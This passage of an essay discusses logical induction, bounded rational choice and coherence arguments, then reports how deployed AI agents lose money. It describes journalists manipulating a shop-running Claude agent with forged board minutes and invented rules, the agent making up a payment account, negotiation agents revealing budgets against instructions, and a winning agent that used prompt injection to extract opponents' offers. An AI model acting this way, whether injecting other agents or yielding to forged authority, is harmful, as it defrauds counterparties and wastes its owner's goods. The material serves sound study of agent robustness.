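Up to day 29, there are plausible worlds in which the sentence is false and the shares are worthless. From day 30, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader has made 10 cents on every share it ever bought. Its net worth never falls below −$26.10 and rises by 10 cents a day forever. More generally, if the price *P*ᵢ on each day *i* is below 1 − *ε*, then once the proof has arrived, the trader's profit after *n* days is

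$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - P_i) > \varepsilon n$$

which grows without limit however small *ε* is. A reasoner that meets the criterion therefore can't underprice a provable sentence like this forever, and in fact its price must approach $1.

Profiting from a list of different sentences is harder, because a trader's money may be tied up for a long time. Suppose every sentence on the list is provable, the proof of the *n*th arrives on day 2*n*, and the reasoner prices the *n*th at 90 cents on day *n*. A trader that buys one share of each new sentence owns 100 shares on day 100. The 50 proven ones have earned it $5, but the other 50 cost $45 and are worthless in some plausible world, so it could be down $40. This possible loss grows without limit, by about 40 cents a day, so the trader doesn't count as exploiting the reasoner under the definition, even though it will win every bet.

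A more careful trader buys one share and waits for the proof before buying another. It buys on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, never risks more than 90 cents, and makes 10 cents each time. It doesn't make its first dollar until day 1,024, but its profit grows without limit, so the criterion rules out these prices too.

Because of traders like this one, a logical inductor can learn patterns long before it receives the proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no single proof covers all inputs. The claim that it does so on input *n* is easy to write down but may take a very long time to check. The inductor's price for the *n*th claim on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the inductor's price on day *n* for "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The inductor also comes to trust its own later prices, with exceptions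 for paradoxical sentences.

A trader can exploit the reasoner through gains that it never collects, so this kind of exploitation differs slightly from the sure loss of an ordinary Dutch book. Suppose the price of a sentence falls towards zero, although the deductive process will never refute it. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. There is always a plausible world in which they all pay. The criterion rules this out even if the process never proves the sentence and no one ever pays the trader. But it permits a finite loss of any size, whereas a tolerance *e* would set a fixed maximum.

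### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to resist infinitely many traders with a single set of prices each day. It merges the traders into one imaginary trading firm, then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

1. It lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
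2. It gives each trader a budget. Otherwise a trader that lost $1 a day could hide the profits of one that made $1 a day. The algorithm scales down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than *b* dollars in any plausible world, and it runs a separate version for each whole number *b*.
3. It adds the orders together, multiplying those of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2^−(*k*+*b*). Only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*. With these weights, all the budgets together put at most $2 at risk.
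4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day *n* can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the firm's profit stays below $1.

Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Here each point of the cube is a set of prices between $0 and $1. The map raises a price if the firm would buy at it and lowers it if the firm would sell. At a fixed point, the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, and it can't profit from either. Suppose the firm's order for a sentence priced at *p* is 10 × (0.7 − *p*) shares. It would buy four shares at 30 cents, sell two at 90 cents, and do nothing at 70 cents, so the algorithm picks a price very close to 70 cents.

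Suppose some efficient trader could exploit these prices. With a large enough budget, its contribution to the firm's profit would grow without limit, while the other traders could lose at most $2 in total. The firm's profit would then also grow without limit, but by step 4 it stays below $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

This proof also puts a ceiling on what each trader can win, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't spell it out. The firm makes less than $1, the others lose at most $2, and the algorithm multiplies the trader's profit by 2^−(*k*+*b*), so

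$$\text{profit of trader } k \text{ with budget } b < 3 \times 2^{k+b} \text{ dollars}$$

The first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, can win less than $12. The limit for the hundredth trader, with the same budget, is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. It may never win close to that much, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

### Changing the class of traders

The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues say it would work equally well for linear-time traders, whose daily computing time grows at most in proportion to the day number. Linear-time traders are a subset of polynomial-time traders, so resisting them is a weaker requirement. The resulting reasoner could run faster, because it would have less to simulate, but it would lose some of its good properties.

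Suppose the *n*th sentence on a list is *n*² characters long. A polynomial-time trader can write down the *n*th sentence on day *n* and profit if its price is wrong, but once *n* is large enough, a linear-time trader doesn't have time to write it down that day. A reasoner that only has to resist linear-time traders therefore has no reason to get the *n*th price right until much later.

If the traders can be any programs, with no time limit, every computable reasoner is exploitable. When a sentence is about its own price, a trader that can run the reasoner's program can work out that price in advance. It then buys one share if the price will be below 50 cents and sells one if it won't. This doesn't break the continuity rule, because the trader fixes its order before it sees the market. It makes at least 50 cents each time, and it never risks more than 50 cents if it waits for the deductive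 process to settle each sentence before trading the next.

The argument applies to any trader that has time to run the reasoner's program. A reasoner that resists all polynomial-time traders therefore can't itself run in polynomial time.

Traders face a similar limit. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that no computable trading rule of a standard kind guarantees a profit on every computable sequence of prices. If the program that sets the prices can run the trader's rule, it can move each price against the trader's holdings. In both cases, the side that can simulate the other has the advantage, so being efficient in absolute terms is not enough.

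### From beliefs to choices

A deployed agent has to make choices as well as form beliefs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) reject the obvious plan of choosing the option with the highest expected utility under a logical inductor's probabilities, because it depends on beliefs about options that the agent doesn't take. If an agent is certain that it will refuse a deal, it never finds out what accepting would have led to, so it may never lose a bet over a mistaken belief about this. The agent could sometimes choose at random to find out, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this.

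In their theory, the agent faces a set of options in each round, picks one, estimates its reward, and then receives the actual reward, which is always between 0 and 1. The agent also considers a list of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent has to meet two conditions.

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
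- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the total amount by which the rewards fall short of the predictions must grow without limit.

Their main example is a bet on the digits of π. In round *t*, the agent can take a sure amount or the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the sure amount alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. Always taking the sure amount earns 0.5 on average, and so does always taking the digit. The best policy is to take the digit when the sure amount is 0.4 and the sure amount when it is 0.6, which earns 0.55 on average. The two conditions lead the agent to this policy as follows.

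1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and predicts exactly that. It is never wrong, so tests can't discredit it. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the sure amount in all but finitely many rounds.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and predicts 0.49. In tests it earns about 0.5, so tests can't discredit it either, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same goes for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
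3. In the long run, then, the agent estimates at least 0.5 when the sure amount is 0.4, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These average 0.55.
4. Since it can't overestimate, it must actually earn 0.55 on average, and it can do so only by making the best choice in almost every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general result of the same kind. If an efficient program can always pick out an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The guarantee holds even against some opponents who can predict the agent. Suppose the agent can take 0.5 for certain, or a box that contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the box, it is empty, so the agent learns to take the 0.5.

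This immunity has gaps, though. Under the theory, the agent should maximise its reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. Suppose an opponent offers a contract that gives 0.6 in the current round but leaves only options worth 0.1 for the next nine. Refusing gives 0.5, and the opponent repeats the offer in the next round. An agent that always refuses earns 0.5 per round, while one that always accepts averages (0.6 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.15. But a hypothesis that recommends the contract and predicts 0.6 is always right, so the two conditions force the agent to accept almost every time.

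The theory also doesn't require the agent to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, no single move guarantees more than 0. If an opponent could foresee every move, the agent could lose every round without breaking either condition, even though picking at random would have protected it.

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent runs an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything will eventually get another try. Like a logical inductor, the agent must use more computing power than the programs it learns from. But the extra factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes, so this agent needs much less computation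 than Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm.

### How long is the long run?

All these guarantees are about the limit, which may be far beyond the life of any deployed agent. In the auction, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 per round, the hundredth would earn 0.9, and the rest are useless. The hundredth can't outbid the first until it has saved more than 0.5. Its total allowance after *n* rounds is one ten-thousandth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which takes more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds to reach 0.5. Until then, the agent earns 0.4 less than it could in nearly every round. A larger allowance would shorten the wait, but the agent would also follow bad hypotheses in more rounds.

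Designers can't calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a provable sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can find, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program would make it possible to decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, which no program can do. For any sentence, one could search both for a proof and for a price that falls outside some margin after the day given for that margin. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1.

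The criterion also doesn't constrain early performance. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices with random numbers for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can win only a finite amount in a finite time.

Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm isn't meant for practical use. It finds prices by brute force, and even with 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations to search. It also can't prioritize the questions that matter to its owner. The researchers suggest trying a small set of fast traders in a limited subject area, with approximate methods for finding prices, but leave open whether this would work well. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the criterion as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

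Some simpler problems do have guarantees that hold from the first day. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which discusses an idealised method of prediction, describes one for a forecaster that averages the predictions of a pool, giving more weight to members that have done well. The usual score is the log loss, which is −ln *p* when the forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened. If the pool has 1,000 members that start with equal weights, the average's total loss never exceeds the best member's by more than ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This is roughly the loss from giving 50% to each of ten coin tosses when the best member knew every result, and the limit is the same after a million predictions. But the guarantee only compares the forecaster with members of the pool, and the forecaster has to learn the outcomes. A logical inductor also has to price sentences that may never be settled, and keep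 those prices consistent with each other.

Another practical approach is to measure how much a clever bettor could extract from a system's current forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) imagines that a language model's probabilities are the opening prices of an automated dealer, which raises a price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. If the model gives a claim probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee works out at

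$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right) \text{ dollars}$$

For the person who gave a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, this profit is about 9.5 cents. The test counts a profit of one cent or more as a failure. Probabilities of 50% and 60% barely fail, with a profit of 1.02 cents. Probabilities of 1% and 89% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit would be 5.7 cents because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

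*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also scores models by the bets that would exploit their forecasts, and discusses how to train models to be more consistent. Testers can compute these scores without waiting for the events to happen. But a good score covers only the groups of questions the testers thought to ask, whereas the logical induction criterion covers every pattern an efficient program could find.

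### Opponents and preferences that the theory leaves out

Deployment is easier than the theory in one respect, because a deployed agent can charge a margin or refuse to deal, while a logical inductor has to trade with everyone at its published prices. A deployed agent can also price claims outside mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences a logical inductor prices could describe the pixels of a webcam image, with the camera serving as the deductive process. Similarly, a purchasing agent could price claims about deliveries and use warehouse records to settle them.

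But polynomial-time traders are a poor model of anyone with a steady supply of inside information. A trader's program can contain any finite list of secrets, and the criterion ensures that its total profit from them is finite, but the program can't receive new secrets each day. Suppose a clerk hears every morning whether a delivery will arrive, while the agent gives it a 50% chance. By trading a ticket that pays $1 if the delivery arrives, the clerk can make 50 cents a day for as long as the job lasts, without any difficult calculation.

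The criterion also sets no requirements for what an agent should want. The traveller with circular preferences could have a logical inductor's beliefs, bet very well on the digits of π, and still pay $150 to end up where it started. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory does govern choices, but it gives every outcome a numerical reward from the start. A ranking by number can't be circular, and any two numbers can be compared, so the theory already assumes orderly preferences and can't be used to show that an agent needs them.

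## People as adversaries

People can't check millions of bets a day, but they can learn new secrets, talk to an agent, and change tactics when one fails. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that people will be unable to exploit the incoherence of sufficiently advanced agents. The agents that companies have deployed so far lose money to people, though mostly for reasons his argument doesn't cover.

### What people could predict

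The argument is about "sufficiently optimised" agents, which training, programmers or the agents themselves have improved a great deal.

1. Incoherent preferences or beliefs correspond to behaviour that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour whenever a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. If a flaw is simple enough for people to predict, the agent can afford to find it too. If it costs enough for people to notice, it is worth fixing.
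4. So people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent.

The taxi rides illustrate step 1 for circular preferences. Arbital also uses the Allais paradox, which breaks the independence axiom. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

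$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})$$

and the second requires 0.09 *u*($5m) > 0.1 *u*($1m), which is the same inequality the other way round.

An adversary can exploit someone who makes both choices by rolling two ten-sided dice, one after the other, to get a number from 00 to 99. A switch determines the prize. At A, the prize is $1 million if the number is 90 to 99, and at B, it is $5 million if the number is 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the person pays a cent to move it to B. If the first digit isn't a 9, they win nothing wherever the switch is. If it is a 9, A now guarantees $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to A. Either way, they end up with what they would have got by leaving the switch alone, minus a cent or two.

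Step 3 limits the claim to people because perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a theorem is to be true, and it answers 40%. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a proof, so the agent answers 60%. If the agent bets at those odds, they can buy a ticket from it for 40 cents that pays $1 if the theorem is true, then mention the lemma and sell the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if both are true. Whenever the second ticket pays, the first does too, so they make at least 20 cents. According to Arbital, an advanced agent may still make mistakes of this kind, but not large ones that people could specifically predict.

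Arbital also describes several loopholes. Some incoherence may not be worth even a little computing power to remove, because even if people could predict it, they couldn't use it to make the agent lose anything. Optimisation might also miss one particular flaw that the agent doesn't mind having. Or someone might run known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or creating other agents. That system could be very capable without being "sufficiently optimised". There might even be something better than probability theory and decision theory that nobody has discovered. Arbital therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

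Step 3 also looks weak for today's language models. It compares what people can work out with what the agent can work out, but people can often succeed by trial and error instead. Developers usually train a model before they release it, so most of the optimisation is finished by the time customers start looking for flaws.

### Why coherence doesn't imply goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has objected that this kind of coherence, even if advanced AI systems have it, doesn't show that they will pursue goals. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. The traveller who pays $150 to go in a circle is incoherent if it is ranking cities, but it might be ranking entire histories, and this might be its favourite. In general, one can give each history *h* the utility

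$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is what happens when the agent acts as it does} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By this standard, even a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximiser. It is also unreasonable to forbid preferences about histories. For example, a musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

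One answer is to count only the features of a history that programmers or training processes might care about. Nobody cares about the exact sequence of a robot's twitches, and most people would consider the circular taxi ride a waste of money. Shah agrees that no one would build an agent with such strange preferences. But the argument then depends on facts about what people want to build, and he doesn't think coherence theorems add much to those facts.

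If Shah is right, an agent could stop whenever its principal tells it to without letting people pump money out of it, because obeying the order can be part of the history it ranks highest. Soares and colleagues found that such an agent is hard to design.

A narrower prediction is that an AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser mainly in situations where people could otherwise exploit it. This would take much less computation than being coherent everywhere, and a system that deals mostly with people would still get many of the same benefits. But the system's consistent behaviour with human customers would then be poor evidence of how it behaves when it trades with other software.

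### A shop that gave away its stock

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shop.

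Claudius refused to order dangerous items, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes, and others used those codes to argue their own prices down. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

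Claudius also made some mistakes without pressure from customers. When one person offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful version of the shop, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It was also instructed to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic considers these procedures one of the most effective changes, and the shop largely stopped making weekly losses.

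Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

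Some of the improvement happened because customers had grown tired of haggling. They tried other tricks instead, such as buying gold bars below the market price. One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic then looked for new adversaries and offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal, where the journalist Joanna Stern ran it for three weeks in late 2025. The Greek newspaper To Vima published her account. The first version of Claudius, which used Sonnet 3.7, was strict while it had only a few customers. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a day when everything would be free. Her colleague Rob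 Barry accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it cut all its prices to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and by then it had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Stern switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long produced forged minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed them, Seymour accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

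Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, causing it to lose track of its instructions. The model also had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's public models. The journalists were playing a game in which they could win free snacks and faced no penalty for lying.

Newer models are better at running a business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models manage a simulated vending machine for a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500, and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. But a good balance in a simulation doesn't show that a model could resist 70 journalists.

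### Which losses came from incoherence

A shopkeeper with inconsistent preferences can lose money without believing anything false. Suppose it sells a cube for $15 to anyone with a discount code, and refunds returned cubes at the list price of $20. A customer with a code could repeatedly buy and return the same cube, making $5 each time. Claudius came closest to this when it went back to offering discounts after deciding to end them, but a bad memory would explain that equally well.

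Most of its other losses have different explanations:

| Loss | Likely cause | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing cubes below cost | False belief about the cost | Showing the agent what it paid |
| Dropping all prices because of an invented rule | False belief about its obligations | Checking the rule with the owner |
| Declaring a free day after 140 messages | Social pressure | Fixing prices outside the conversation |
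| Handing out discount codes and free snacks | Misplaced helpfulness | A minimum price that the agent can't change |

Several causes can combine. A model that tries to please may be quicker to accept a customer's story and also more likely to give in when the customer keeps asking.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave more like a friend who wants to be nice than a business. If so, making their preferences coherent wouldn't have fixed this. Suppose Claudius scored each dollar of profit as 1 and each delighted customer as 30. Giving away a cube that cost $25 would then score 5, while refusing would score 0, so it would give away cubes at every opportunity. By Omohundro's definition no one would be exploiting Claudius, because it would be getting something it valued more than the money, but Anthropic would still lose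 $25 on each cube. An agent can therefore satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, and meet Yudkowsky's standard, and still give away its owner's stock.

### Agents that buy

Shopping agents can face dishonest sellers. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a November test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If all nine models did the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus's record is encouraging, but a real scammer whose fake deal failed would try another.

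Shopping agents also make many mistakes when no one is trying to scam them. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test by Visa in which they failed nearly half the time. To measure the damage dishonest sellers do, a tester would have to give the same agents the same tasks with honest sellers and compare the losses.

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied a subtler weakness, and Nordqvist summarises their results in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (2026). Eight models chose between coffees in a simulated shop. They had to request each product detail separately, and in some sessions each request cost a simulated $10. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

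| Instruction | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Find the lowest price by weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask how much the packages weighed, so they couldn't compare unit prices. An agent with perfectly orderly preferences might also skip the request, since spending $10 to save $1 on coffee would be foolish. But a shop with small packages and low sticker prices could profit from making the weights tedious to find. The owner can reduce this risk by asking for the best price, which the models mostly found when told to, even at $10 a request.

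Sellers can also make prices confusing without hiding anything. In the simulated market of *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), AI buyers can see every fee, but the same contract can come in a simple or a complicated form. The buyers have a limited number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to work out the total. Both forms cost the same, so any difference in the buyers' choices must come from the difficulty of the calculation, not from false information.

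Experiments that change how a shop presents its products provide better evidence of inconsistent preferences. In over 80,000 experiments on 17 agents, researchers at the MIT Media Lab varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges, and found strong biases in the agents' choices (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 2025). *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a marketing cue by the price increase it can offset. For example, if agents are as willing to pay $22 for a lamp with a "bestseller" badge as $20 for the same lamp without one, the badge is worth $2 to the seller. The study also found a strong bias towards whichever option comes first.

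A bias towards the first option can make an agent prefer A to B on one page and B to A on the next. Suppose coming first is worth $2 to an agent that is otherwise indifferent between the two. A seller could put B at the top and charge the agent $1 to swap its A for a B, then put A at the top and charge $1 to swap back. The agent would have the same item as before and $2 less. This is a money pump, and the seller needs no mathematics to run it. An agent that remembered the first swap might refuse the second, and most sellers would find it easier to put their most expensive product first. Yudkowsky expects optimisation to remove this kind of costly and predictable incoherence. His claim is about agents far more optimised than these, so the experiments don't refute it, but they do suggest that designers shouldn't assume it already holds.

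### Many people, with tools

An agent that can handle a typical customer may still lose to the most inventive one. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of finding a trick that works, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If *p* is 1%, this is about 51% for a newsroom of 70 people and over 99.99% for 1,000 customers. People who can see each other's attempts should do even better, because they can build on the ones that nearly worked.

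People also share their successes. Long and Barry did the persuading, but when the prices dropped to zero, the whole newsroom could take free snacks. In a public shop, a trick that costs the owner $20 each time would cost $100,000 if someone posted it online and 5,000 people copied it, and those people wouldn't need any skill or patience.

Individuals get tired of attacking an agent, as Anthropic's employees did, but new people can take over. Testing with the same ten employees every week can therefore mislead testers, because the agent's losses may shrink as the employees get bored, even if the agent is no harder to fool. Bringing in the journalists was a better test than continuing with the same staff.

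Finally, people use AI in their attacks. Stern thought the forged board minutes were obviously AI-generated. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), scammers have used AI to create online shops, and AI bots have then unwittingly steered shoppers to them. People have also used a strategy found by computer search to beat Go programs far stronger than themselves.

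This makes Yudkowsky's standard less reassuring. Step 3 of his argument compares the agent with people who do their own thinking, but a person with a capable model may find flaws that no one could have predicted unaided. Such a person's abilities depend largely on the best model they can access.

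## Other AI agents as trading partners and opponents

When both sides of a deal use AI agents, the two agents are often built on the same model or on models that are about equally capable. An opposing agent replies in seconds, can hold thousands of conversations at once and can keep haggling indefinitely. It may also have practised on a copy of the agent it faces. But most of these agents will be there to trade, and an agent that treats them all as attackers will miss good deals.

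### Speed, scale, patience and practice

When an AI agent buys for a customer, a seller's speed can matter more than its price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, where some agents order meals or hire contractors for customers and others represent the businesses. The businesses send proposals, and the customer's agent picks one and pays. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Replying first typically made a business 10 to 30 times more likely to get the sale. A seller's agent could exploit this bias by instantly sending a mediocre offer. A customer could reduce the risk by making the agent wait for several offers and then compare them in random order.

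A seller could also fill the search results with hundreds of automated shops. In the same market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when their agents saw 100 search results instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to more unsuitable businesses clutters an agent's context and makes the early offers, which it tends to accept, more likely to be poor.

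An AI agent's owner can partly control how patient it is in a negotiation by writing instructions into its prompt, whereas human negotiators can't easily choose how much delay bothers them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. They told each agent how much to value a deal made one round later. At a setting of 0.9, the payoff shrinks by 10% with each round of delay, and at 0.4 it shrinks by 60%. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain in how the two sides split the gains. A round takes seconds, so the owner may lose almost nothing by letting the agent hold out. The best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

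An opponent that has practised on copies of an agent is harder to defend against. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so entrants who tried out their instructions in the practice environment were rehearsing on the same model that their opponents would use. Every agent then negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means giving a model text that it mistakes for instructions. This made its opponents reveal what they might offer, and the agent then pushed back whenever they proposed anything worse than that.

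Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to reliably identify the winners. A company could run that many overnight. Suppose one approach in 500 makes an agent give in. An opponent that tries 1,000 approaches on a copy of the agent has about an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, and it can then succeed against the real agent on the first attempt. Blocking customers after several failed attempts wouldn't help, because all the failures would happen on the opponent's own computers.

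### What a weaker negotiator costs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew its owner's budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree. To measure the financial cost of using a weaker model, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as an evenly matched baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. The table covers the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

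| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Payment compared with the even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% less |
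| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Weaker buyers paid up to about 2% more, while weaker sellers received about 9.5% less on average. One likely reason is that the retail price gave buyers an obvious ceiling, while sellers could lower their prices a long way before reaching the wholesale cost. The payments are averaged in dollars, so the price of a house affects them far more than the price of a phone.

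An opponent can't learn a buyer's budget from a copy of the buyer's model, but it may be able to get the budget just by asking the buyer's agent. Some buyers' agents revealed budgets above the retail price, despite instructions not to reveal them unless necessary. The sellers then raised their offers towards the budget, and the buyers accepted. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. For the same kinds of product, the average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower with the highest budget than with the lowest.

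Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how having a weaker agent affects the prices people get when trading real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded on their behalf without asking for approval. In two of four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus rather than Haiku was selling it, and for $2.45 less when Opus was buying, differences of 12% to 13% on an average price of about $20. In one case, Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38.

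The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. An owner who reads only the completed deals may therefore never find out that the agent bargains badly, because that would require seeing what another agent could have got for the same goods. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

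A more capable model doesn't always get the larger share of the gains from a deal, though. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the seller could make goods for 30 a unit and the buyer could resell them for 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring the cost of delay. Stronger models created more value, but how they divided it depended heavily on which company had trained them. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to its American rivals. Testing an agent against copies of itself can therefore fail to show how it will do against another company's model.

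### Why a worse bargain is not a money pump

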